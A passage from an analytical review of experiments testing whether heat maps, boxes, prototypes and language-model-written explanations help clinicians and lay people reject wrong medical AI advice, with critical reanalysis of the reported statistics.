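A non-significant difference is not proof of no difference, and how much it rules out depends on its margin of error. If clinicians' individual accuracy scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

SE = s √(1/231 + 1/226).

If *s* were 25 percentage points, for example, the standard error would be about 2.3 points, and the 95% interval around the gain of 2.2 would run from roughly −2 to +7. Heat maps may then have made things slightly worse or undone more than half of the damage, but they did not undo all of it. For the interval to include a full recovery of 11.3 points, *s* would have to be about 50, the largest standard deviation that a percentage can have.

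The accuracy figures also don't measure how often clinicians rejected wrong advice, because a model that responds to age is sometimes right by accident. Some 84-year-olds do have pneumonia. If the advice was correct for half of the judgements, and heat maps made no difference to those, an overall gain of 2.2 points would mean a gain of 4.4 points when the advice was wrong, which would still be small compared with the harm.

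A better heat map would probably not have changed the result much, because these were designed to be obvious. But the clinician has to understand the explanation and what it is communicating, as Jabbour remarks in the University of Michigan article. A patch of colour over the collarbones shows which part of the image the network used, but doesn't indicate that age was involved. A hospital doctor could easily have concluded that the colouring was imprecise and the diagnosis still sound. That would not be foolish, because heat maps for correct outputs often miss the disease too, as Arun and colleagues found.

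Many participants also lacked the knowledge to make sense of an odd heat map. Two-thirds (66.7%) did not know that AI could be systematically biased with respect to patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie, and fewer than a third had used clinical decision support before. Clinicians who have learned to expect models to use shortcuts might get more from a heat map, just as forewarned participants got more from TCAV in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed experiment.

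The format gave participants little opportunity to learn how a model behaves. Someone who works with one model for months may notice that it flags nearly all of the oldest patients, but six vignettes that mix standard and biased models are too few to show such a pattern. Jabbour and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample was younger than average, that a web survey differs from a clinical setting, and that clinicians other than those who treat the patients might understand the explanations better. Radiologists are the most likely to do so, because they look at many more films and would recognise at once that the highlighted structures were bones.

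Automation bias could also cause more errors on real wards than in the survey. In an editorial that AuntMinnie quotes, Rohan Khera and colleagues expect the time pressure on clinicians to compound these errors. They also point out that deferring to the model benefits patients when it performs well, which fits the small gains with the standard models.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on ordinary hospital staff to catch a model's systematic faults by looking at heat maps. According to the University of Michigan article, the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers in its guidance to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. The experiment is weaker evidence about trained users, and it does not establish whether explanations help with isolated errors, which even a model with no systematic bias makes.

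### Boxes and prototypes

ChestAId, the simulated tool in the RSNA's illustrations, made isolated errors. In the experiment, 220 American physicians each read eight chest X-rays with its advice. Of these, 132 worked in radiology and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters of the 220 were residents, doctors still in specialist training. The advice was right for six of the X-rays and wrong for two, chosen at random for each physician. Each piece of advice came with a random confidence score between 65% and 94%.

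One thing the study varied was the form of the explanation. Some physicians saw a local explanation, which was a box drawn around the important region of the patient's film. Others saw a global explanation, which showed a typical film of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's film, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. Three radiologists made all the explanations by hand, trying to imitate a realistic, high-performing system.

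| | Box on the patient's film | Prototype beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

*Physicians' diagnostic accuracy in the ChestAId experiment.*

When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes were clearly more accurate. When it was wrong, roughly three in four answers were wrong with either kind of explanation, and the 2.5-point difference between the two kinds could easily be chance. The 95% interval for that difference would run from about −11 to +6 points even if all the answers were independent. The real uncertainty is greater because many answers came from the same physicians and concerned the same films.

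Boxes may have raised accuracy by leading physicians to accept the advice with less checking, which helps when three-quarters of the advice is correct. Physicians spent about 19 seconds considering the advice with boxes and about 23 with prototypes. The researchers combined speed and agreement into a measure they called simple trust, which is high when a physician quickly settles on the AI's diagnosis. Boxes raised simple trust for both right and wrong advice.

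Another interpretation is that boxes make checking faster. One film showed a rib fracture, a small finding that a reader can confirm once it is pointed out. When the advice was correct, physicians diagnosed the fracture in 64% of readings with a box and 46% with a prototype. When the tool wrongly reported a lung nodule on the same film, physicians were right in 6 of 27 readings with a box and 2 of 31 with a prototype. A box around a nodule that isn't there gives the reader a specific area to check. But on a normal film that the tool wrongly labelled as pneumonia, physicians did worse with a box (6 of 28) than with a prototype (11 of 28). These samples are much too small to choose between the two interpretations, and both could be true of different findings.

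The effect of explanations also depended on the physician's expertise and the confidence the tool displayed, at least when the advice was right. Physicians outside radiology benefited from boxes only when the tool showed high confidence, and radiologists only when it showed low confidence. The radiologists who prepared the explanations drew less precise boxes and chose subtler prototypes for low-confidence advice, so the result mixes the effect of the displayed confidence with that of the explanation itself.

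The physicians were mostly unaware of these effects. The type of explanation had no clear influence on how useful they thought the advice was or how confident they felt in their diagnoses. Radiologists did have some sense of which advice was poor, as they rated right advice about 1.2 points more useful than wrong advice on a scale from −4 to 4. For the other physicians, the gap was about 0.4.

No group in this experiment saw the advice without an explanation, and nobody recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so the results can't show whether either explanation was better than none or how many wrong answers the advice caused. They do show that physicians given either of two common kinds of explanation, both made by experts, were highly vulnerable to isolated errors in the advice. If the figures are taken at face value, the team-accuracy formula favours boxes over prototypes for any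 model that is right more than a quarter of the time, even though boxes did not visibly help physicians spot its mistakes.

An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2023), which Kayser and colleagues cite, did compare visual explanations with none. The explanations improved the diagnoses of physicians who were not radiologists. But the advice was correct, so this result concerns the acceptance of good advice.

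### Medically correct reasons for wrong outputs

Kayser and colleagues included a condition without explanations, used a real model's errors, and rated how medically correct each explanation was. Averaged over all images, the 85 doctors and medical students were about equally accurate whether they saw no explanation, a heat map, a text explanation, or both. Their accuracy differed between these conditions when Kayser and colleagues analyzed the model's right and wrong outputs separately.

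When the output was wrong, participants who saw only text were the least accurate, trailing those with heat maps by 6.2 percentage points and those with both by 7.3 points. They also agreed with the AI more often overall, 67.3% of the time compared with an average of 63.8% for the other versions. This helped when the output was right but the explanation was poor. In those cases, participants with text were 6.6 points more accurate than those with heat maps, because a poor text explanation was less likely than a poor heat map to make them reject the correct output.

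When an output was wrong but its explanation contained mostly correct medical information, participants who saw the explanation were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the output than participants who saw no explanation.

An explanation of a wrong output can be medically correct because of how the three expert radiologists rated explanations. If they thought an output was wrong, they judged how well its explanation picked out findings on the film that would be relevant to the suggested diagnosis. Suppose a partly collapsed lung causes a hazy shadow at the base of the right lung, and the model wrongly suggests pneumonia. The explanation describes a hazy shadow at the right base that may represent pneumonia. This is medically correct, since the film does show a shadow there and pneumonia can cause one.

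A doctor who checks this text against the film will find the shadow and feel that she has verified the diagnosis, but she has verified only a finding that pneumonia shares with several other conditions. In one case from the experiment, the model wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung and gave explanations that the radiologists rated highly. Participants who saw those explanations tended to accept the error.

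This kind of error is likely because of how the model produced its texts. The network first predicted a finding, and a second component then wrote the text from both the image and that prediction. This component was trained on sentences from real radiology reports, which link a finding to its evidence. When the prediction was wrong, it therefore wrote up the best available evidence for the wrong finding in the language of a radiology report.

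Heat maps worked better than texts as a warning that an output was wrong. A heat map helped participants when its quality matched the output (a good map with a right output, or a poor map with a wrong one) and hurt them otherwise. In the mismatched cases, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. When participants correctly rejected an output, they rated less medically correct heat maps as more useful, which suggests that they had treated a strange map as a reason for doubt. Texts showed no such pattern.

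In the matched cases, participants did best with text and a heat map together, by 7.1 points over text alone and 4.5 over heat maps alone. The paper gives two figures for the advantage over no explanation, 4.3 and 6.3 points. Kayser and colleagues think participants combined the two sources to work out whether the AI was right. For example, text that describes fluid on the right is easier to doubt when the heat map highlights the left.

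These results show a limit to what better explanations can achieve. If a developer improved the text generator until everything it wrote about a film was true, wrong outputs would come with convincing explanations just as right ones would. That would help when the output was right, but it would make the explanations less able to reveal errors.

Kayser and colleagues report that, in this experiment, explanations of wrong outputs generally contained much less correct information than explanations of right ones. This looks more hopeful than the result from Chapagai and colleagues, who found that the concentration of a heat map on the chest hardly distinguished true flags from false ones. But the radiologists who rated the explanations also judged the outputs, and a radiologist who has already decided that a patient doesn't have pneumonia may rate a map meant to show it more harshly. Participants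 who had not yet decided couldn't use that knowledge, so the gap in ratings may exaggerate how much warning the explanations gave them.

Participants also did not appear to investigate poor explanations, since they spent no more time on them than on good ones. They took 36.0 seconds per film without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with a text and 43.1 with both, and the extra time went on reading the explanation.

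The individual figures warrant some caution because Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons, and some effects were no longer significant after they corrected for this. The advantage of text plus heat map in matched cases remained significant. Advice counted as wrong if most of the three radiologists judged it wrong. These radiologists agreed with one another only moderately, although the team left out films on which one radiologist was sure of a finding and another ruled it out. The participants were not specialist radiologists, who might have recognised the collapsed lung in the example without help.

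### Scrambled reasons for an insulin dose

Clinicians have less to look at when they judge treatment advice than when they read an X-ray. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The system explains each dose by listing the ten items that contributed most to it, such as yesterday's blood glucose or an earlier injection, and how much each raised or lowered the dose.

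In a study by He and colleagues, eight clinicians chose doses for the same 40 cases in three rounds: alone, with the recommended dose, and with the dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between rounds, and nobody told the clinicians that the cases were the same. Measured against an expert panel's doses, their average error fell from 1.14 units alone to 1.01 with the recommendation and 0.89 with both the recommendation and its explanation.

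The last of these steps was not statistically significant, and practice may explain some of it because the rounds always came in the same order. Confidence rose more clearly, from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49. The explanations made clinicians more confident in their doses but did not clearly improve the doses.

He and colleagues then tested whether the clinicians were responding to the content of the explanations or merely to their presence. In 10 cases, they shuffled the explanations so that each item appeared with another item's contribution. For example, a low glucose reading might appear as a reason for more insulin. Experts checked that none of the shuffled items described a rare but plausible situation. The recommended doses didn't change, and the clinicians didn't know that the explanations had been shuffled.

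When the explanations were shuffled, their benefit shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially among the four junior clinicians. The content of the explanations therefore seems to matter. If clinicians responded just to the presence of an explanation, as participants shown random highlights in hotel reviews partly did, the shuffled versions should have helped about as much as the real ones.

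It is less clear how the clinicians responded to the nonsensical explanations. If they had recognised the nonsense and ignored it, they should have done about as well as with the recommended dose alone, so a reversal suggests that it led some of them away from a good dose. But He and colleagues report the result only as a benefit score that combines dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence. The score could also have fallen because some clinicians kept the right dose but felt less sure of it, which would be a sensible reaction to a nonsensical explanation.

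Another limitation is that the test gave clinicians sound advice with bad reasons, a confusing explanation in Kayser and colleagues' terms, which is the reverse of the situation that matters for detecting failure. It shows how a faulty explanation can undermine good advice. To learn whether explanations help clinicians catch a dangerous dose, researchers would have to change the model's dose and let it generate the explanation for its own mistake. They would also need more than eight clinicians and 10 cases.

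*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) offers weaker evidence still. Wagner and Schlippe surveyed 33 people, 15% of them medical students, about eight kinds of explanation for chest X-rays, and showed them one right and one wrong diagnosis with each. They report that 50% of participants trusted false diagnoses across all the methods. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. The most popular combination, a box with a written report, led to 32% false and 20% partly false ones. The ranking of the methods means very little, because each was tested with only one wrong diagnosis and the errors could come from an unusually difficult X-ray rather than from the explanation.

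### The experiments on one scale

Another experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), reports separately how people responded to right and wrong advice from AI systems that combine several kinds of data. Some participants saw only the overall advice. Others also saw what each kind of data suggested, with plain-language explanations. The experiment is best treated as evidence about how people in general take advice, not about clinicians in particular.

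With the fuller display, participants followed right advice more often (77.4% vs. 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% vs. 43.8%). These rates give a d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, of about 0.31 with the bare advice and 0.38 with the fuller display. Both values are low, and the difference is slight. Overall performance still improved, from 61.8% to 66.9%, because the AI was right 75% of the time.

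The table puts the results on the scale of most interest here, the change in accuracy when the advice is wrong.

| Experiment | Change in what people saw | Change in accuracy on wrong advice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heat map added to a biased model's output | +2.2, not significant |
| ChestAId | Box instead of prototype | −2.5, not significant |
| Kayser and colleagues | Text instead of heat map | −6.2 |
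| Kayser and colleagues | Text alone instead of text with heat map | −7.3 |
| Kayser and colleagues | Highly rated text instead of no explanation | −10.1 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Explanations and separate advice from each kind of data added | −8.4 |

*A minus sign means that people did worse at resisting wrong advice. The figure for Jabbour and colleagues covers all judgements made with biased models, including any on which the model was right. The insulin experiment has no comparable figure.*

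An average of the rows would be meaningless because they do not measure quite the same thing. Only the first, fifth and last rows use advice without an explanation as the baseline, and the fifth covers only wrong outputs with good explanations, which were the hardest to resist. In the last row, part of the change may have come from giving clinicians separate advice based on each kind of data.

Explanations seem to help people resist wrong advice when the fault is visible in the explanation itself, and to make resistance harder when the explanation looks sound. The only positive figure comes from heat maps that highlighted something plainly irrelevant, and even that gain, among hospital clinicians, was small and uncertain. The largest loss comes from texts that described the film correctly. In the ChestAId experiment, where experts tried to make the explanations realistic, physicians were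 wrong about three times in four whichever explanation they saw. Citations may also make a wrong answer look sound. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians' resistance to incorrect advice was 92% without a supporting citation and 35% with one.

The size of these changes should also be compared with the harm that wrong advice does by itself. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points from the unaided baseline. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports a similar fall in a professional dermatology task, from 51.0% to 43.9%, or 7.1 points (95% interval 5.3 to 9.0). The gaps were far larger in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, but they also include the benefit of correct suggestions. Sánchez reports that very experienced readers were 82.3% accurate with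 a correct suggestion and 45.5% accurate with a wrong one, while moderately experienced readers were 81.3% and 24.8% accurate.

A small loss doesn't always mean people were good at spotting errors. In the dermatology task, participants whose own first answer was right kept it 85% of the time when the AI disagreed. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10% of the time. They resisted wrong advice largely because they resisted advice in general, so an explanation that made them more receptive would have led them to accept more of the AI's wrong answers as well as more of its right ones.

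## Do written explanations from language models help or mislead?

A language model can explain an output in fluent medical prose, which is easier to follow than a heat map and may be harder to doubt. Kayser and colleagues tested text from a model trained on radiology reports. Two experiments published in 2026 tested text from general-purpose language models, and their results seem to conflict. In one, written explanations misled lay people and helped physicians less than any other display. In the other, radiologists who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis.

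### A justification written to order

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how people use AI advice on photographs of skin. It is a preprint of the study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The 623 lay participants each judged whether each of 12 lesions was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The model classified 10 of the 12 correctly.

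Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays: the model's output with its confidence, a heat map, three similar images, or a written explanation. Participants answered before seeing the model's output in half of the conditions and after seeing it in the other half.

A separate image classifier chose the diagnosis. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, then received the photograph and the classifier's answer, with instructions to explain the diagnosis in short bullet points, list only criteria it was certain of, and add nothing else. The instructions did not allow for doubt about the diagnosis, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have encouraged a confident tone. But because the diagnosis was the same in all four displays, the comparison isolates the effect of the text.

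| Display | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*Change in lay people's accuracy after they saw the model's output, in percentage points, from Xu and colleagues.*

Written explanations produced the largest gain when the model was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. Compared with the model's output alone, they increased the gain by 4.8 points and the loss by 6.5. Neither difference is statistically significant alone, but their sum is (11.3 points, 95% interval 1.0 to 21.6). This is the pattern to expect if written explanations made people more willing to follow the model without making them better at judging it.

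The team-accuracy formula shows when that trade is worthwhile. If the model is right with probability *m*, text and the bare output break even when

4.8*m* = 6.5(1 − *m*), so *m* = 6.5/11.3, or about 0.58.

Text therefore beats the bare output only when the model is right more than about 58% of the time. At the experiment's 83% accuracy, the formula gives text an advantage of 2.9 points, which matches the table. Text would leave lay people better off than no AI only if the model were right at least 61% of the time. Between 58% and 61%, they would do better with text than with the bare output, but best with no AI. These thresholds are rough because the underlying estimates are uncertain, and they assume that people would respond the same way to a less accurate model.

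One of the classifier's errors shows how GPT-4V's explanations misled people. The classifier called an atypical mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V explained that one half of the lesion did not match the other. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, and this mole was somewhat irregular, as atypical moles are. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V rarely invented features but often cited criteria that the lesion met only partly or unclearly. A lay person would not know how much irregularity a harmless mole can have.

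Lay people also paid little attention to the quality of the text. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and for how well it supported the diagnosis. When the model was right but the explanation was poor, text raised accuracy by 11 to 12 points more than heat maps did and by about 9 points more than similar images did. When the model was wrong but the explanation was rated highly, text lowered accuracy by 12 points more than heat maps did (95% interval 1 to 23). When the model was wrong, text also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

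### Were the physicians resilient?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw photographs of skin conditions, including atopic dermatitis, Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin, and entered up to three possible diagnoses without a list of choices. On average, the model was right on about 79% of their images.

The physicians' unaided first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the model's bare output, 21.6 with heat maps, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with text. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with only the model's prediction. They did on average, but the 8.1-point difference between text and the bare output was not significant (95% interval: 20.7 points worse with text to 4.4 points better). Most of the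 difference came from cases where the model was right. Text may have made physicians less likely to accept correct advice, but this cannot be established from the data.

Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy with any display, with estimated changes of 0 to 2.1 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, Xu explains that an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge, whereas a less experienced user may treat it as part of the evidence.

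This account is plausible, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. Physicians started at 11.5% accuracy, so theirs could not fall much, whereas lay people started at about 70%. Suppose a physician mistakes a photograph of pityriasis rosea, a common rash, for atopic dermatitis. If the model's answer is psoriasis and she adopts it, she has followed wrong advice, but her accuracy doesn't change because her first answer was also wrong. The low starting point could therefore explain much of the physicians' apparent resilience. This is an inference from the study design, and testing it would require counting how often physicians adopted the model's wrong diagnosis.

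Xu and colleagues measure reliance another way, by calling participants "deferential" if they got wrong every image that the model got wrong. This measure also depends on unaided skill. With two such images, a physician who ignored the model and was right 11.5% of the time would get both wrong, and so count as deferential, in 78% of cases (0.885²). A lay person who ignored the model and was right 70% of the time would count as deferential in only 9%.

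The best evidence that expertise matters comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. After adjustment for other characteristics, physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely than students to be deferential (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0). Participants who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely to be deferential than those who knew less. Because everyone did the same task, its difficulty cannot explain these differences. But people with more knowledge will sometimes get an image right on their own when the model is wrong, and one such answer is enough to avoid being classed as deferential. Some of the difference may therefore reflect what physicians know about skin rather than how they treat advice.

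The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the model (65.8% against 72.5% among lay people). Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. They may be right, but the label would put weaker participants in the deferential group even if everyone were equally easy to mislead.

### Confidence, and who answers first

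Written explanations had one apparent benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI. When the model was wrong, the correlation was also stronger with text than with the other displays. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the text and therefore thought harder.

A correlation of 0.49 with the reported p-value of 0.010 implies about 26 data points, probably one for each physician. If so, the correlation shows that more accurate physicians tended to be more confident, but not that a physician could tell which of her own answers to doubt, as she would need to do to catch an error.

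Xu and colleagues also tested whether it matters who answers first. In the human-first condition, participants gave a diagnosis, saw the model's output and answered again. In the AI-first condition, they saw the output with the photograph, answered, and then reconsidered with the output hidden. By the second answer, both groups had received the same information and were about equally accurate. Among physicians, the human-first group was 2.0 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 9.1 points less to 5.0 points more.

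Deference seemed to increase when people saw the model's output first, though none of the differences in the preprint was statistically significant. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average. Among physicians with written explanations, it was 19.0 points higher, or 12.1 after adjustment. Among physicians with the bare output, the adjusted difference was close to zero. This pattern would make sense if a fluent argument is most persuasive to someone who has not yet formed an opinion, but the measure of deference has the weakness already described.

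Columbia DBMI reports that clinicians who saw the suggestion first became "noticeably more likely to defer to it", but the preprint's tests support a weaker claim, that showing a written explanation first may be risky even for physicians. The preprint's advice to have clinicians answer first is one of several proposed interface changes, and this experiment alone would not justify adopting it.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

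Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, studied specialists doing a task closer to their usual work. The 101 American radiologists in the study had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each typed a diagnosis for the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, which combine a short description of the patient with one or two CT or MRI images.

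Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group of 24 had no AI support. Another 24 saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, 30 saw its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, and 23 saw a chain of thought, in which GPT-4 worked through the case step by step before naming a diagnosis. In this study, GPT-4 made the diagnosis itself, from the same images and description that the radiologists saw.

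| | Diagnosis alone | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists agreed when GPT-4 was right | 81.2–90.1% | 75.0–87.7% | 90.8–94.0% |
| Radiologists agreed when GPT-4 was wrong | 25.0–30.6% | 63.3–80.0% | 30.4% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no support | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |

*Results from Spitzer and colleagues. The ranges separate outputs with correct explanations from those with incorrect ones. GPT-4's accuracy and the agreement rates for the list refer to its first item.*

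Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without support (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those shown only the diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). They also did better than those shown the list. The benefit over no support was similar when specialists judged cases from their own subspecialty, so there is no sign that expertise removes it, at least among radiologists.

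Radiologists who saw the list agreed with a wrong first item at least twice as often as those in the other two groups agreed with a wrong diagnosis. The lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step explanations 189, so length alone cannot be the reason. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. This would explain only some of the errors, because the second item was right in three of the seven cases where the first was wrong.

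### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped because it lets physicians check how the model arrived at its diagnosis, accept sound advice and correct mistakes. If that explains the advantage over the diagnosis alone, radiologists who saw the reasoning should have followed wrong advice less often than those who saw only the diagnosis. They followed it 30.4% of the time, compared with 25.0% or 30.6% for radiologists with the diagnosis alone, depending on whether the brief explanation was correct. The reasoning appeared to protect against wrong advice only in comparison with the list.

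GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases with step-by-step reasoning and five with the diagnosis alone, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The wrong cases also differed between formats. The radiologists did not answer before seeing the advice, so some of their agreement with wrong diagnoses may reflect mistakes they would have made anyway.

The reasoning group also had better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 15 cases out of 20 to 16. Each case is worth 5 points of a radiologist's score. If no radiologist would have solved the extra case alone, and nine in ten followed the correct advice, that case would add 4.5 points to the group's average, well over half of the 7.2-point advantage. It would add less if many radiologists would have solved the case anyway.

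The agreement rates allow another check. Combining the figures for correct and incorrect explanations, using the numbers of cases that the percentages imply, radiologists followed about 89% of right advice with the diagnosis alone and 92% with the reasoning. The share of all answers that were correct because radiologists agreed with a correct model was therefore

0.75 × 0.89 ≈ 67% with the diagnosis alone, and 0.80 × 0.92 ≈ 74% with the reasoning.

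The difference of about 7 points accounts for nearly all of the advantage. Correct answers given against wrong advice made up about the same share of the total in both groups. These answers came from four cases in the group that saw the reasoning and five in the group that didn't, so the reasoning group may have done slightly better on each such case. But the reasoning group did better mainly because its model was right more often and its radiologists followed the model more often when it was right.

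Radiologists given the reasoning were hardly better at telling right advice from wrong than those given the diagnosis alone. Their discrimination, measured by d′, was about 1.9 on these combined rates, compared with about 1.8. Radiologists given the list were clearly worse, with a d′ of at most about 0.8.

When the diagnosis was correct, radiologists agreed with it 94.0% of the time if the reasoning contained errors and 90.8% of the time if it did not. If they had been checking the reasoning, the errors should have made them more doubtful. The cases may have differed in difficulty, and a radiologist can sensibly accept a diagnosis she can see is right even if the reasoning is flawed. Still, these figures do not support the idea that radiologists caught errors by following the steps.

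To address the objection about GPT-4's accuracy, Spitzer and colleagues fitted a regression that accounted for whether its diagnosis and explanation were correct in each case. After this adjustment, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times higher with step-by-step reasoning than with the diagnosis alone, which would raise a radiologist's accuracy from 75% to about 83%. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4's accuracy does not fully explain the benefit. But the regression estimates one overall effect for right and wrong advice together, so it cannot show whether the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors or mainly helped them accept correct diagnoses.

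They also compared the formats on only those cases where every format was right, or every format was wrong, in both diagnosis and explanation. On these cases, the advantage disappeared. Radiologists' accuracy was 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning, compared with 77.6% without support. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this restriction removes the cases on which support made the most difference. The remaining cases must also have been almost all ones that GPT-4 got right, because the list group usually followed wrong advice and still scored 95.8%. The comparison therefore suggests that format matters little when everyone receives the same correct diagnosis, but it cannot test whether reasoning helps people reject a wrong one.

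In a separate analysis that adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage over the diagnosis alone fell just short of significance (p = 0.081). The two groups had 23 and 24 radiologists, so a few unusually skilled readers could noticeably shift the result. Another 42 people agreed to take part but did not finish, which could bias the comparison if the less careful ones quit because of the long texts.

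The reasoning could still have helped in the way Fok and Weld describe, by pointing radiologists to findings they could confirm on the scan. This improves accuracy when the model is right, but it does not protect a hospital against the model's errors.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The two experiments' results overlap. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the 95% interval for the effect of text on physicians, compared with the output alone, ran from −20.7 to +4.4 points. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the interval for the effect of step-by-step reasoning, compared with the diagnosis alone, ran from +0.3 to +14.2 points. A benefit of a few points would be compatible with both, but the tasks were so different that there is no reason to expect a single true effect.

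The studies differ most importantly in how the text related to the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4V defend an answer that another model had already chosen, so the text could not make the diagnosis more accurate. Spitzer and colleagues had GPT-4 reason its way to an answer, and its accuracy changed with the format. A hospital choosing between two ways of using a language model would want to include that gain in accuracy, but a test of whether reading an explanation improves a clinician's judgement has to exclude it. Xu and colleagues' design is better suited to that test.

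The participants also differed in how much of the text they could check. A radiologist can usually tell whether a CT scan shows the finding the text describes, and knows which other diseases could cause it. The primary care physicians had only a single photograph, with no history or examination, and usually failed to name the disease without the model. Many may have been no better able to judge the text than a lay person, even if they were more suspicious of it.

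Neither of the two experiments shows that written explanations helped professionals reject wrong advice more often than the model's output alone. For lay people, written explanations increased the harm from wrong advice. Kayser and colleagues found a similar problem among doctors and medical students reading X-rays, so a medical education does not reliably prevent it.

### Would newer models change the result?

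Both experiments used GPT-4-generation models. Xu and colleagues collected their data between March and September 2024. Spitzer and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2025, but with a version of GPT-4 from February 2024. Newer models should make fewer errors, but when they do err, their explanations may be more convincing.

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) tests a more recent way of using language models in explanations. A user asks about a heart disease prediction, such as which inputs contributed most for patient 42, and a language model selects the analysis that should answer the question. The system then runs the analysis and displays the result in a fixed template. The language model never receives the result, so it cannot misreport it or turn it into a persuasive story. This removes what seems to have misled lay people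 in Xu and colleagues' experiment, but the template may still show a feature attribution that gives no sign of error.

Five people with backgrounds in health care compared the assistant with a conventional dashboard that offered the same analyses. They saw strengths in both, and all three who gave interviews wanted a combination. Barbu and colleagues did not include a condition that showed only the prediction, so their study cannot show whether either way of delivering explanations helped people notice a wrong prediction.

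For lay people, a more accurate model would increase the advantage of written explanations over the bare output. Suppose they used a melanoma model that was right on 950 of 1,000 lesions, and responded to right and wrong outputs as they did in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Compared with the bare output, explanations would add about 46 correct answers where the model was right and lose about 3 where it was wrong, raising overall accuracy by more than 4 percentage points. But if the three lost answers were for melanomas that the model had called harmless, the explanations would leave three more people with an untreated cancer.

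## Do explanations make clinician and model more accurate together?

An explanation can lead clinicians to accept more bad advice and still raise their overall accuracy if the model is usually right. Many researchers have studied explanations, but few have checked whether this happens by comparing the model's output with and without an explanation.

### Two melanoma studies

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a model that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' terms. The model checks a magnified photograph of a lesion for a fixed list of features, such as grey patterns or black dots at the lesion's edge. It classifies the lesion as melanoma if it detects at least two of the melanoma features. The explanation names the detected features and outlines the areas that most influenced the detection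 of each.

The 116 participants, nearly all dermatologists, each judged a set of 15 images of melanomas and harmless moles in three rounds at least two weeks apart. They worked alone in the first round, saw the model's diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis with its explanation in the third. Nobody told them that the images were the same each time.

The dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of the percentages of melanomas and moles they classified correctly) rose from 66.2% when they worked alone to 72.3% when they saw the model's diagnosis. It was 73.2% when they also saw the explanation, but that further increase could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Adding explanations improved the scores of 52 participants and lowered those of 34. The model alone reached 81%, so the dermatologists would have scored higher on average by always accepting its diagnosis.

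Explanations had a much clearer effect on participants' confidence and trust. Compared with the diagnosis alone, explanations raised participants' confidence in their own answers by about 12% and their trust in the model's answers by about 18%.

They also agreed with the model slightly more often, on 79.5% of images instead of 77.1%. On the images that the model got wrong, agreement went from 63.0% to 67.9%, a rise that was not statistically significant. If the model was right on 81% of the images, agreement on those images must have been about

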